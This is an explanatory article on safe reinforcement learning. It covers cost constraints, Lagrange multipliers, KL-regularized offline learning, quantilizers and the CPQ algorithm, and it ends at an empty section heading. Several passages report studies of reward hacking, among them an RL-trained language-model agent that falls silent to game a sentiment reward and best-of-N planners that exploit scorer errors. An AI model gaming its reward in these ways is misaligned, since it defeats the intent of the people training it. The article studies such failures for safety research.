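# Safe Skill Priors and Guide Policies in Reinforcement Learning

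## Reinforcement learning under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. Trial and error works well in games and simulators, where a failed attempt wastes only a little computing time, but on a physical robot, in a car or in a hospital, a failed attempt can break something or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning methods aim to keep such harm low once the agent is trained, and some also aim to keep it low during training.

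Safe skill priors and guide policies are methods for the harder case, where the agent must stay safe while it learns the target task. The agent first learns safe behavior in a controlled setting where mistakes do no real harm (a simulator, a laboratory or recorded data), then reuses that behavior in the target task.

### A robot arm and a box

A robot arm might have to lift a small object out of an open box without touching the sides. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) tested its method on grasping tasks of this kind, inspired by the game Operation. At each time step, the arm is in some state $s$, which consists of its joint angles and speeds and the positions of the object and the walls. The arm takes an action $a$, a small motor command, then moves to a new state and receives a reward $r$, which here is 1 when the object clears the rim and 0 otherwise. The arm's policy, $\pi(a \mid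 s)$, gives the probability of each available action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the arm collects more reward.

The arm maximizes the expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The reward comes only at the end of the lift, so the arm gets no direct information about whether any particular nudge along the way helped. A critic provides an estimate. It is a second learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the return the arm will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The learning algorithm then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimated returns. Because the critic learns from experience, its estimates can be badly wrong for actions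 that are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data.

Nothing so far discourages the arm from scraping the box. One could subtract points for each contact, but how many? Too few, and the arm drags the object up the wall because that is quicker. Too many, and it learns to sit still. The usual answer is to keep safety in a signal of its own, a cost $c$, which here is 1 on every step at which the arm touches a side and 0 on every other step. A constrained Markov decision process is a task with both signals and a cost limit $d$. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write the problem in its standard form:

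$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A second critic, the safety critic, estimates future cost just as the first estimates future reward. The agent starts without knowing the dynamics, the reward function or the cost function, so it learns the cost of touching the wall by touching it.

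### Three meanings of "safe"

The limit in the formula applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in some episodes. With $d = 1$ and no discounting, an arm that makes 99 clean lifts and then grinds against the wall for 100 steps on the hundredth has an average cost of exactly 1, so it counts as safe. Real policies show a milder form of this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the trained policies of several algorithms on a simulated swimming robot in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, with a cost limit of 25 per episode (one complete attempt at the task). One algorithm's policies had an average cost of 21.3 but exceeded the limit in 38% of episodes.

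Slack and colleagues use a stricter requirement: in every state, the chance that the policy's next action causes a violation must be at most $\epsilon$. This rules out the grinding arm, since no step may be much riskier than any other. But small risks add up over a long task. If $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a lift takes 100 steps, with independent risks, the arm touches the box at least once in 63% of lifts. A limit of 0.0001 per step is enough to keep the risk for the whole lift to 1%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes a looser per-step limit among seven common formulations. It bounds the expected cost at each time step, averaged over all the states the agent might be in by then, so a policy can meet it even if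 a few of those states are very dangerous, provided that many others are harmless.

Even the strict per-step limit covers only the present step, and by the time a risk is detected it may be too late to avoid a violation. Suppose the arm is 20 millimeters from a wall and moving straight at it at 200 millimeters per second, and its motors can slow it by at most 500 millimeters per second every second. It needs 40 millimeters to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever it does, even though it hasn't violated the limit yet. At half the speed it would need only 10 millimeters and would stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) makes this distinction between the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraints now, and the feasible set, the states from which they stay satisfied.

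Hao and colleagues define the feasible set for one given policy. The more common definition asks whether any policy at all would do: a feasible state is one from which some policy can avoid every future violation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, turns this into something a critic can learn. Let $h(s)$ be positive when the arm is violating the constraint and negative when it has clearance, say $-20$ for 20 millimeters of free space. Then define

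$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t),$$

the worst moment of the trajectory under the best possible policy. A state is feasible exactly when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. For the slow arm the value is $-10$. For the fast one it is $+20$ (pretending that the wall would not stop it). The third requirement is then that from every feasible state the policy causes no violation, ever. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, give the relation that makes the quantity learnable step by step when the dynamics are deterministic: the worst violation after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the larger of $h(s)$ and $V_h^*(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. From infeasible states nobody can ask for zero violations, so their method aims there for the smallest worst-case violation instead.

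Setting $d = 0$ in the average-cost formula rules out violations in theory, since cost is never negative. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that almost no policy passes this test in practice, because a learned cost critic has small errors everywhere and hardly ever outputs exactly zero. $V_h^*$ leaves a margin for error because it is negative in safe states.

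Wachi and colleagues note that stricter safety requirements usually reduce reward, and that the right choice of requirement depends on the application. They also group algorithms by when safety has to hold. Some aim for safety only after learning has converged, while others aim for it during training as well. Most of the well-known algorithms for the average-cost problem belong to the first group, probably because of how that problem is usually solved.

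### Putting a price on cost

The standard way is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as a price on cost. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected cumulative cost. Instead of the constrained problem, the agent maximizes

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d),$$

and after each round of learning the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

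with a small step size $\alpha$. While the policy is over the limit, the price rises and cost becomes less attractive. Once the policy is under the limit, the price falls and the agent can pursue reward more freely. If all goes well, the two settle at a policy that earns as much as it can within the limit.

The problem is that the penalty grows only after violations have happened. Apart from the floor at zero, $\lambda$ is its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all past excess cost. Suppose the arm has $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the untrained arm touches the box for 41 steps of a typical lift. Each update then adds 0.04 to $\lambda$. With 50 lifts per update, $\lambda$ reaches 0.4 after 500 lifts and about 20,000 steps of contact. (If contact drops sooner, $\lambda$ also rises more slowly.) At the start of training, the policy also moves the arm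 more or less at random, and the safety critic has no information about where the walls are.

The penalty weight also adjusts late. It is still high when the policy becomes safe, then falls until the policy's cost exceeds the limit again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repeated swings in cost during training to this lag.

They trained simulated vehicles with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and a classical multiplier that started at 0.001, again with a limit of 25 per episode. On a task in which a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards, 90% of training episodes went over the limit, and the average cost was 84. On three other car and racecar tasks, the share was between 47% and 81%. Their own update rule, which borrows a disturbance-cancelling controller from control engineering, cut the share to 50% on the button task and to 21% on the best of the other three. That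 is a large improvement, but these rates would still be alarming for a physical machine.

A four-legged robot violated the limit far less often under the same classical method, in under 1% of training episodes on three tasks and 14% on a fourth. This is probably because it had not yet learned to walk and so reached few hazards, rather than because it had learned to be cautious.

Changing the underlying algorithm does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues say that SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a more data-efficient learner, finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

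### Why the agent must know something first

Even a cleverer learner could not start from nothing and learn the task without risking contact with the box, and the reason has little to do with the choice of algorithm. Suppose two boxes look identical to the arm. In the first, a nudge to the left opens the only route out. In the second, the same nudge cracks a glass wall. The arm's experience is the same in both boxes until it makes the nudge, so it must behave the same way in both. If it ever nudges left, it breaks the glass in the second box, but if it never does, it never learns to get the object out of the first. To tell the boxes apart without risking the glass, the arm needs information from outside its own experience.

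In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) make the same point about high-risk environments in general, that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. The agent cannot return from some of those states. Conventional algorithms assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but Wachi and colleagues observe that this assumption fails in many practical applications, where an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

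Researchers were supplying agents with outside knowledge long before deep learning. The 2015 survey sorts the early work into initial knowledge, policies derived from demonstrations, and teacher advice. The winners of a 2009 helicopter-control competition seeded an evolutionary algorithm with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. García and Fernández argued that a teacher should stay available, because later exploration takes the agent into states its initial knowledge doesn't cover. Their PI-SRL algorithm called on the teacher whenever the current state was too far from every state in memory. They tested it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business-management task in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. They later replaced the fixed distance threshold with a gradually rising probability of taking advice, since help that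 starts only at the threshold may come too late.

### Recorded data, and how far a policy strays from it

Everything described so far is online learning, in which the agent acts in its environment while it learns. In offline learning, the agent learns without acting, from a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories. These were produced by a data policy, which could be an earlier controller, a human operator, or an unknown mixture. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of the safe offline problem, which is to find, from the recordings alone, the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cumulative cost stays within a limit. Offline training cannot cause a violation because the arm doesn't move, but the finished policy can cause one the first time it controls the arm, particularly if it favors actions that the recordings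 hardly cover.

The methods below draw outside knowledge from recordings and simulators, and the agent can reuse this knowledge in three forms. The first is behavior regularization, a penalty or limit that keeps the new policy close to the data policy, as in the work of Zheng and colleagues. The second is a set of skills, learned building blocks of behavior through which the agent must act. Slack and colleagues intend these skills to make most of what the agent can easily do safe from the start. The third, used by Yang and colleagues, is a guide, a safe policy from the controlled setting that acts in place of the new policy, the student, while the student is still unreliable.

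"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and a data policy $\pi_\beta$ in a given state, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the arm has two actions, lift straight or tilt, and the data policy lifts straight 90% of the time. A new policy that chooses each action half the time has a divergence of $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. A new policy identical to the data policy has a divergence of zero.

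The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. For the same pair, the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi)$ is about 0.37 nats. If the data policy never tilts, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$ is infinite as soon as the new policy tilts with any nonzero probability, while the reverse divergence is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats when the new policy splits evenly between lifting and tilting. The formula uses only the action probabilities, so shifting 40 percentage points from lifting to tilting gives the same 0.51 nats whether tilting is harmless or drives the arm into the wall.

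## What staying close to past behavior guarantees

A policy that exactly reproduces a safe data policy is equally safe. Behavior regularization assumes that a policy close to a safe data policy is nearly as safe. Some definitions of "close" give a useful bound on how much safety can be lost. The most common definition, a limit or penalty on KL divergence, gives one only when the divergence over a whole episode is very small.

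### Methods built for a different problem

The first methods for staying close to recorded data addressed the critic's unreliable estimates for out-of-distribution actions and had little to do with harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these estimates the central danger of offline learning. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that some of them are far too high because no data contradict them. The policy makes the problem worse by favoring the actions with the highest estimates, which tends to select the overestimated ones. An online agent would try such an action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action.

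Four well-known algorithms address this in different ways. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning, 2019) trains a generative model of the recorded actions and lets the policy choose only among actions the model proposes, with small adjustments. BRAC (behavior-regularized actor-critic, 2019) penalizes the policy for diverging from an estimate of the data policy. CQL (conservative Q-learning, 2020) lowers the critic's values for actions that are unlikely under the data. TD3+BC (2021) takes TD3, an existing online algorithm, and adds a term that pulls the policy toward the recorded action.

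None of the four algorithms uses a cost signal. If the recordings come from a driver who runs red lights, running red lights is familiar behavior, and all four leave it available.

Such methods generally rely on pessimism, which means judging an option by the low end of what the data allow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains this with a choice among slot-machine arms, where the agent picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. The agent therefore prefers an arm with an average reward of 0.8 over a thousand pulls to one with an average of 0.9 over two pulls. This protects the agent from disappointing rewards, but whether it also protects anyone from harm depends on what is in the data.

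### Three kinds of closeness

The loosest requirement is that the new policy stays within the support of the data policy: $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$ wherever $\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = 0$. This rules out actions that the data policy never takes in a given state, but the new policy can still often take an action that the data policy takes only once in a million steps.

A stricter requirement caps the probability ratio, so that $\pi(a \mid s) \le k\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ for every action. Since cost is never negative, multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over the actions gives

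$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,c(s,a) \;\le\; k \sum_a \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,c(s,a).$$

In any state, the expected cost of the next action is at most $k$ times what it would be under the data policy. If the recorded operator's next move touches the box with probability 0.1%, a policy with $k = 10$ touches it with probability at most 1%. This bound holds for every cost function, including one that nobody has thought to write down.

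The third requirement is a bound on the KL divergence. A cap of $k$ on the ratio implies a divergence of at most $\ln k$, and a finite divergence implies that the new policy stays within the data policy's support, but neither converse holds.

The ratio argument comes from *Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the actions of some trusted distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each remaining action ten times as likely as before, so $k = 1/q$. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, and that no other strategy with the same cost guarantee does better. MIRI also notes that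 quantilizers behave poorly when the same choice comes up repeatedly and when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

An approximation that takes little compute is to draw $N$ actions from the trusted policy and execute the one with the best score. The probability that an action is among the draws is at most $N$ times its original probability, and only drawn actions can be executed, so this method has $k = N$. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking …* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles and human hands nearby. The scorer was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, and it gave equal weight to predicted safety and predicted progress. Increasing $N$ from 1 to 75 changed the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free scorer, the share fell to 4.5%.

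So the worst case, a 75-fold increase at every decision, didn't happen. But the scorer was penalizing predicted violations throughout, which probably explains the result better than closeness to past behavior does. Khattar and colleagues picked out a banana-placing task because it shows the failure. In that task, violations rose from 40% of episodes with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. They also replayed a fixed set of decisions under one type of error, allowing only candidates that the scorer predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that still violated a constraint rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contains more actions that are wrongly predicted to be safe.

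### Small divergences over a long episode

KL divergence allows much more than a ratio cap does. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the data policy's episodes contain a violation, and a fraction $q$ of the new policy's. Checking only whether an episode contains a violation discards everything else about it, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. So if the divergence between the two policies over the whole episode is at most $D$, then

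$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; D.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $D = 0.5$ nats, the largest $q$ that satisfies this is about 0.13, so a violation that happened in 0.1% of episodes could now happen in up to about 13% of them. Half a nat is a small divergence. The arm that switched from tilting 10% of the time to tilting half the time diverged by about that much in a single decision. A policy with a ratio cap of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ over whole episodes would also stay within half a nat, but its violation rate could rise only to 0.165%.

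The difference arises because KL divergence is an average. Making one rare outcome 130 times as likely adds a large logarithm to the sum, but that logarithm is weighted by only 0.13, and the other 87% of episodes hardly change. A simpler formula, Pinsker's inequality, limits the change in the violation rate to $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 50 percentage points here and so an even weaker guarantee.

Most methods measure divergence per step. The divergence over an episode is the expected sum of these per-step divergences along the states that the new policy visits. The environment adds nothing to the sum, because it responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Over 100 steps, 0.005 nats per step adds up to 0.5 nats. At 0.05 nats per step, the total is 5 nats and the violation rate can reach 80%. At 0.07 nats per step, the bound no longer limits the violation rate, because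 a policy that causes the violation every time can have a divergence as low as $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats.

Ratio caps have the same problem. Suppose the recorded operator moves the gripper slightly left or right with equal probability, and the gripper hits the wall only after ten lefts in a row. In a ten-step episode, that happens with probability 1 in 1,024. A policy with $k = 2$ at each step can double the probability of going left, so it can go left every time and be certain to hit the wall. The one-step bound still holds at every step, because the first nine moves have no cost under either policy and the new policy then reaches a state that the old one almost never reached. Quantilizers fail in the same way in repeated decisions, so a cap or divergence limit should apply to the whole episode.

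Where the penalty is computed also matters. Offline methods usually compute it in recorded states, but the sum above is over the states that the new policy visits. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly points out that a small divergence on the prompts used for training does not bound the unsafe rate on other prompts.

### A shortcut, safe or not

In practice most algorithms set no hard limit. They subtract a penalty with some weight $\alpha$ and maximize $\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$, where $r(a)$ is the estimated return of action $a$ in the current state. The best policy has a closed form. Define

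$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\beta(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\alpha\big),$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals $\alpha \ln Z - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. It follows, as *GARDO* (2025) notes for image generators, that the odds between two options are the old odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference over $\alpha$.

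Now give the arm a shortcut. The data policy takes it with probability 0.001, and it earns 6 more than the usual lift.

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Factor $\exp(6/\alpha)$ | Probability of the shortcut | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 403 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 163,000 | 99% | 6.8 |

Halving the weight $\alpha$ twice makes a rare behavior nearly certain. The calculation uses only the data probability, the reward advantage and $\alpha$, none of which measures cost, so the table is the same whether a diagonal lift moves the object through clear air or drags it up a glass wall. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with faulty reward checks, makes the general point that the penalty depends on the policy and the reference, not on which outcomes are really bad. The penalty therefore keeps bad outcomes rare only if they are rare under the reference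 and the divergence is small.

Subtracting a cost of 6 from the dangerous shortcut would put its probability back at 0.1%, but then the safety would come from the cost signal.

Tuning $\alpha$ is not enough on its own, because a high weight suppresses both shortcuts and a low weight allows both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem for flawed rewards. With a mediocre reference policy, a strong penalty limits performance, while a weak one lets the agent exploit the flaws.

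*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in four small gridworlds: a safe policy frozen after pretraining, one that exploited an error in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. It tested whether any weight on a KL penalty, applied to how often a policy visits each state and action, would rank the third policy first. In two gridworlds, no weight did this for any of the ten random seeds, with either of two ways of choosing actions. In another, a suitable weight existed for 40% of seeds with one way and for none with the other. The penalty did reasonably well only in the fourth, where a suitable weight existed for 50% of seeds with one way and 100% with the other. Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it requires knowing which policy is the good one.

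### Staying inside the data for good

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) argues that offline agents are safe anyway, provided that their data are. A pessimistic agent assigns very low value to whatever lies outside its data, and the critic passes that low value back to earlier states. The agent therefore avoids even familiar moves if they would take it out of the data many steps later. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, without being given the constraint, in which the cost is 1 for every state and action absent from the data and the limit is zero.

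It follows almost immediately that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. This holds for any reward. The recorded operators needn't have been safe, because one can delete the unsafe steps from the data.

This is a long-term form of the support requirement. It is better than the one-step form for the same reason that feasibility is better than the absence of a current violation, which is that it takes later states into account. When the arm is moving toward the wall too fast to stop, its present state may well be in the data. But once the collisions have been deleted, every continuation from that state runs out of data, so a pessimistic critic gives it a low value too. Plain imitation does not consider later states, so it copies the recorded move in each state, including the moves that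 led up to a deleted collision.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign flipped. In one dataset, a simulated one-legged hopper stayed upright for an average of 457 out of a possible 1,000 steps. Agents trained on this dataset with ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, stayed up for practically all 1,000 steps with zero rewards and for 998 with reversed ones. With the correct reward they stayed up for 840, probably because that reward also increases with speed.

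The effect depends on how the data came about. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so long recordings tend to be good ones, and staying within the data amounts to staying upright. For a running robot whose episodes all have the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behavior. On datasets that mixed several policies, wrong rewards generally hurt, because there were many ways to remain inside the data and some of them were bad. More varied data made the agents more dependent on the reward. (Later researchers have turned the test around. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three wrong rewards to identify datasets that are too easy to be informative.)

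The choice of algorithm also matters. On one dataset for a two-legged walker, CQL with zero rewards stayed up for only 105 steps, compared with 840 for the recorded policy. The wrong reward was probably not the main reason, since CQL reached only 130 steps with the correct reward after the researchers removed the falls from the data.

None of these tests measures violations directly. To do so, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a positive cost from 16 datasets of simulated robots driving among hazards, then trained two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, on the remainder. If the premise held exactly, violations should nearly vanish. Instead, the average cost per episode exceeded the limit of about 34 on 7 of the 16 datasets with ATAC and on 10 with PSPI. In tasks where the robot drives in circles, the average cost reached about six times the limit. These results are still comparable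 to those of methods designed for safety, since the best such method for each dataset exceeded the limit on 9.

So safe data helped but didn't provide the safety that the theorem guarantees. One likely reason is that a robot's states are continuous, so a neural network has to estimate which states the data cover. Deleting the collisions leaves gaps in the data, and the network may treat these as covered because there are safe points on either side. Choosing the strength of pessimism is also a practical problem. For each dataset, Li and colleagues tried four strengths and kept a safe one if there was one. They had to run the policies to find out which were safe, which is harmless in a simulator but could do serious damage with a physical arm.

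### When the reference is itself a guess

So far we have assumed that the data policy is known. Usually it isn't, so the algorithm measures closeness to a model that imitates the recordings. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can remove much of the protection.

KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose the operator never tilts the object. Finitely many recordings can't establish this, so an imitator trained on them gives tilting a probability of, say, 0.1%. The operator's divergence from the imitator is then 0.001 nats. A new policy that tilts 13% of the time is within about half a nat of the imitator, but its divergence from the operator is infinite. Training the imitator reduces the operator's divergence from it, but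 safety requires the new policy's divergence from the operator to be small.

The main theorem shows that this gap is hard to close with more data. It assumes an idealized imitator that gives some weight to every computable rule for how the operator might behave, and more weight to shorter rules. Each rule has a variant that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, and pursues maximal reward from then on. Both fit the recordings equally well, because the event isn't in them. If it takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the switch, the variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Once the event occurs, a policy can therefore pursue maximal reward at a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits. With $\Delta = 20$ that is about 14 nats, whether the policy goes on for a hundred steps or a million. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events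 that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the supply of such events shrinks extraordinarily slowly.

The imitator in the theorem is far beyond anything that can be built, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and the result matters only if near-maximal reward is a bad thing. But the mechanism still applies to a robot arm. A cautious imitator leaves some probability on actions that the operator would never take, and training a policy on reward shifts it toward those actions if they earn more.

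Cohen and colleagues found the same mechanism in a language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The same pretrained model, Mixtral, served as both the student and the imitator. When its divergence from the imitator was limited to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing at all, since an empty exchange counts as neutral and earns a steady half point per reply. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which further silence added little because the imitator then assigned it a higher probability. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A policy within 10 nats of real human conversation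 could fall silent like this almost every time only if at least one in about 22,000 real conversations did the same, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many do. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agent fell silent at least as often, although the divergence per step was lower.

The same mechanism appears in the experiments of *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), though the paper does not address the theorem. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. At every step, the planner took the plan of a policy cloned from demonstrations, generated 256 noisy variants, and averaged them with exponential weights based on a learned reward. This is the optimum from the shortcut example, with the variants in the role of the data policy. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 out of 10 runs. With a reward learned from 300 human comparisons and a high $\alpha$,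 the planner opened it in 20 out of 20. At every setting of $\alpha$ at or below 0.1, it failed in all 20 runs. The usual accuracy check on held-out comparisons had given no warning. The paper measured task performance and did not measure violations, but it shows that the planner lost the skill that made the cloned policy worth staying close to.

More pessimism gave the best protection. An oracle that knows the true return ranks 100 pairs of the planner's proposals (on a real robot, a person would have to do this). The rankings are used to estimate the size of the reward's errors, and the planner stops concentrating its weights where errors of that size could cancel the expected gain. On the drawer task and one other, this kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return.

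Cohen and colleagues also use pessimism. They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the operator gives it. As long as a model in which the operator never tilts remains plausible, the imitator gives tilting a probability of zero, and any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator must avoid it. If the true model of the operator is among the plausible ones, any policy that meets a KL limit relative to this imitator also meets it relative to the operator. Similar pessimism, applied to values instead of probabilities, produces the survival instinct in Li and colleagues' agents.

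Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might come close, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic. The lowest probabilities add up to less than one wherever the plausible models differ, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. In a state unlike any recording, every action may have zero probability under at least one model, and then someone else has to act.

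## Offline learning with an explicit safety signal

When every recorded step is labeled with a safety cost, an offline learner can distinguish a dangerous shortcut from a harmless one. It could not do this just by staying close to the policy that collected the data. The labels also let it learn from unsafe recordings instead of discarding them. However, it has to estimate a new policy's future cost without running that policy, which is difficult.

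### The DSRL recordings

Most researchers in this area test on DSRL, a collection of more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, small robots navigate among hazards, or legged and swimming robots move under a speed limit. In the 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs or circles inside a boundary. In the 9 MetaDrive tasks, a car drives in traffic. To get a mixture of cautious and reckless behavior, Liu and colleagues trained several online algorithms under many cost limits, recorded the trajectories, and thinned out those with nearly the same reward and cost.

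DSRL results use two rescaled scores. Normalized reward is

$$\frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the policy's average return and the other two terms are the lowest and highest recorded returns. A score of 0 therefore matches the worst recording, and negative scores are possible. Normalized cost is the average cost per episode divided by the cost limit, and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. Halving the limit doubles the normalized cost of the same policy, so costs from different papers are comparable only at the same limit.

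Since this is a limit on the average, a policy can pass with violations in every episode.

### When closeness and safety conflict

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) pointed out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying close to the data can conflict with staying safe when the data contain unsafe behavior. This conflict can arise in the obvious approach, which adds a safety critic with a Lagrange multiplier to an offline method that stays close to the data.

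Suppose that in some state half of the recorded actions scrape the box, and the cost limit allows scraping 1% of the time. Any policy that meets the cost limit has a KL divergence of at least 0.64 nats from the data policy. If the closeness limit is 0.1 nats, every permitted policy scrapes at least 28% of the time, whatever the multiplier's value.

Deleting the unsafe recordings removes the contradiction, but it also removes their good parts. If an operator lifts quickly and scrapes the rim at the very end, the first half of the recording is still fast and clean. Xu and colleagues wanted to stitch such pieces to the safe endings of other trajectories.

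Their algorithm, CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning), drops the closeness limit and treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe. It begins with a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the recorded actions. The encoder turns an action into a distribution over latent vectors, the decoder turns a latent vector back into an action, and training pushes the encoder's output toward a standard normal distribution. CPQ flags an action as unfamiliar when its encoding is far from that distribution, and raises the safety critic's estimate for flagged actions above the cost limit. The reward critic $Q_r$ then learns from

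$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le d\}\; Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

where $Q_c$ is the safety critic, $d$ the cost limit, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An action with too high a predicted cost thus contributes no future return, whether it is known to be dangerous or merely unfamiliar. The policy maximizes the same filtered estimate. (Zero is a pessimistic value only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative.)

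The CPQ experiments used three simulated walking and running robots, with motor torque as the cost. Half the data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward within the cost limit than two offline methods with added Lagrange multipliers. One of those methods, BEAR-Lagrangian, had one multiplier for cost and another for closeness to the data, and the two rose in turn until the reward had little influence on the policy.

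CPQ's inventors noticed that its detector sometimes flags familiar actions and that the inflated cost estimates spread to neighboring actions. On the wider range of DSRL tasks, CPQ was too cautious on some tasks and unsafe on others. On AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot should run forward under a speed limit, the robot stayed safe but did nothing useful. Its normalized cost was 0.00 and its normalized reward was −1.01, on a scale where the worst recorded episode would score 0. On CarButton1, where a car must press the right button among hazards, CPQ's cost was 40 times the limit.

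### Learning the worst future violation

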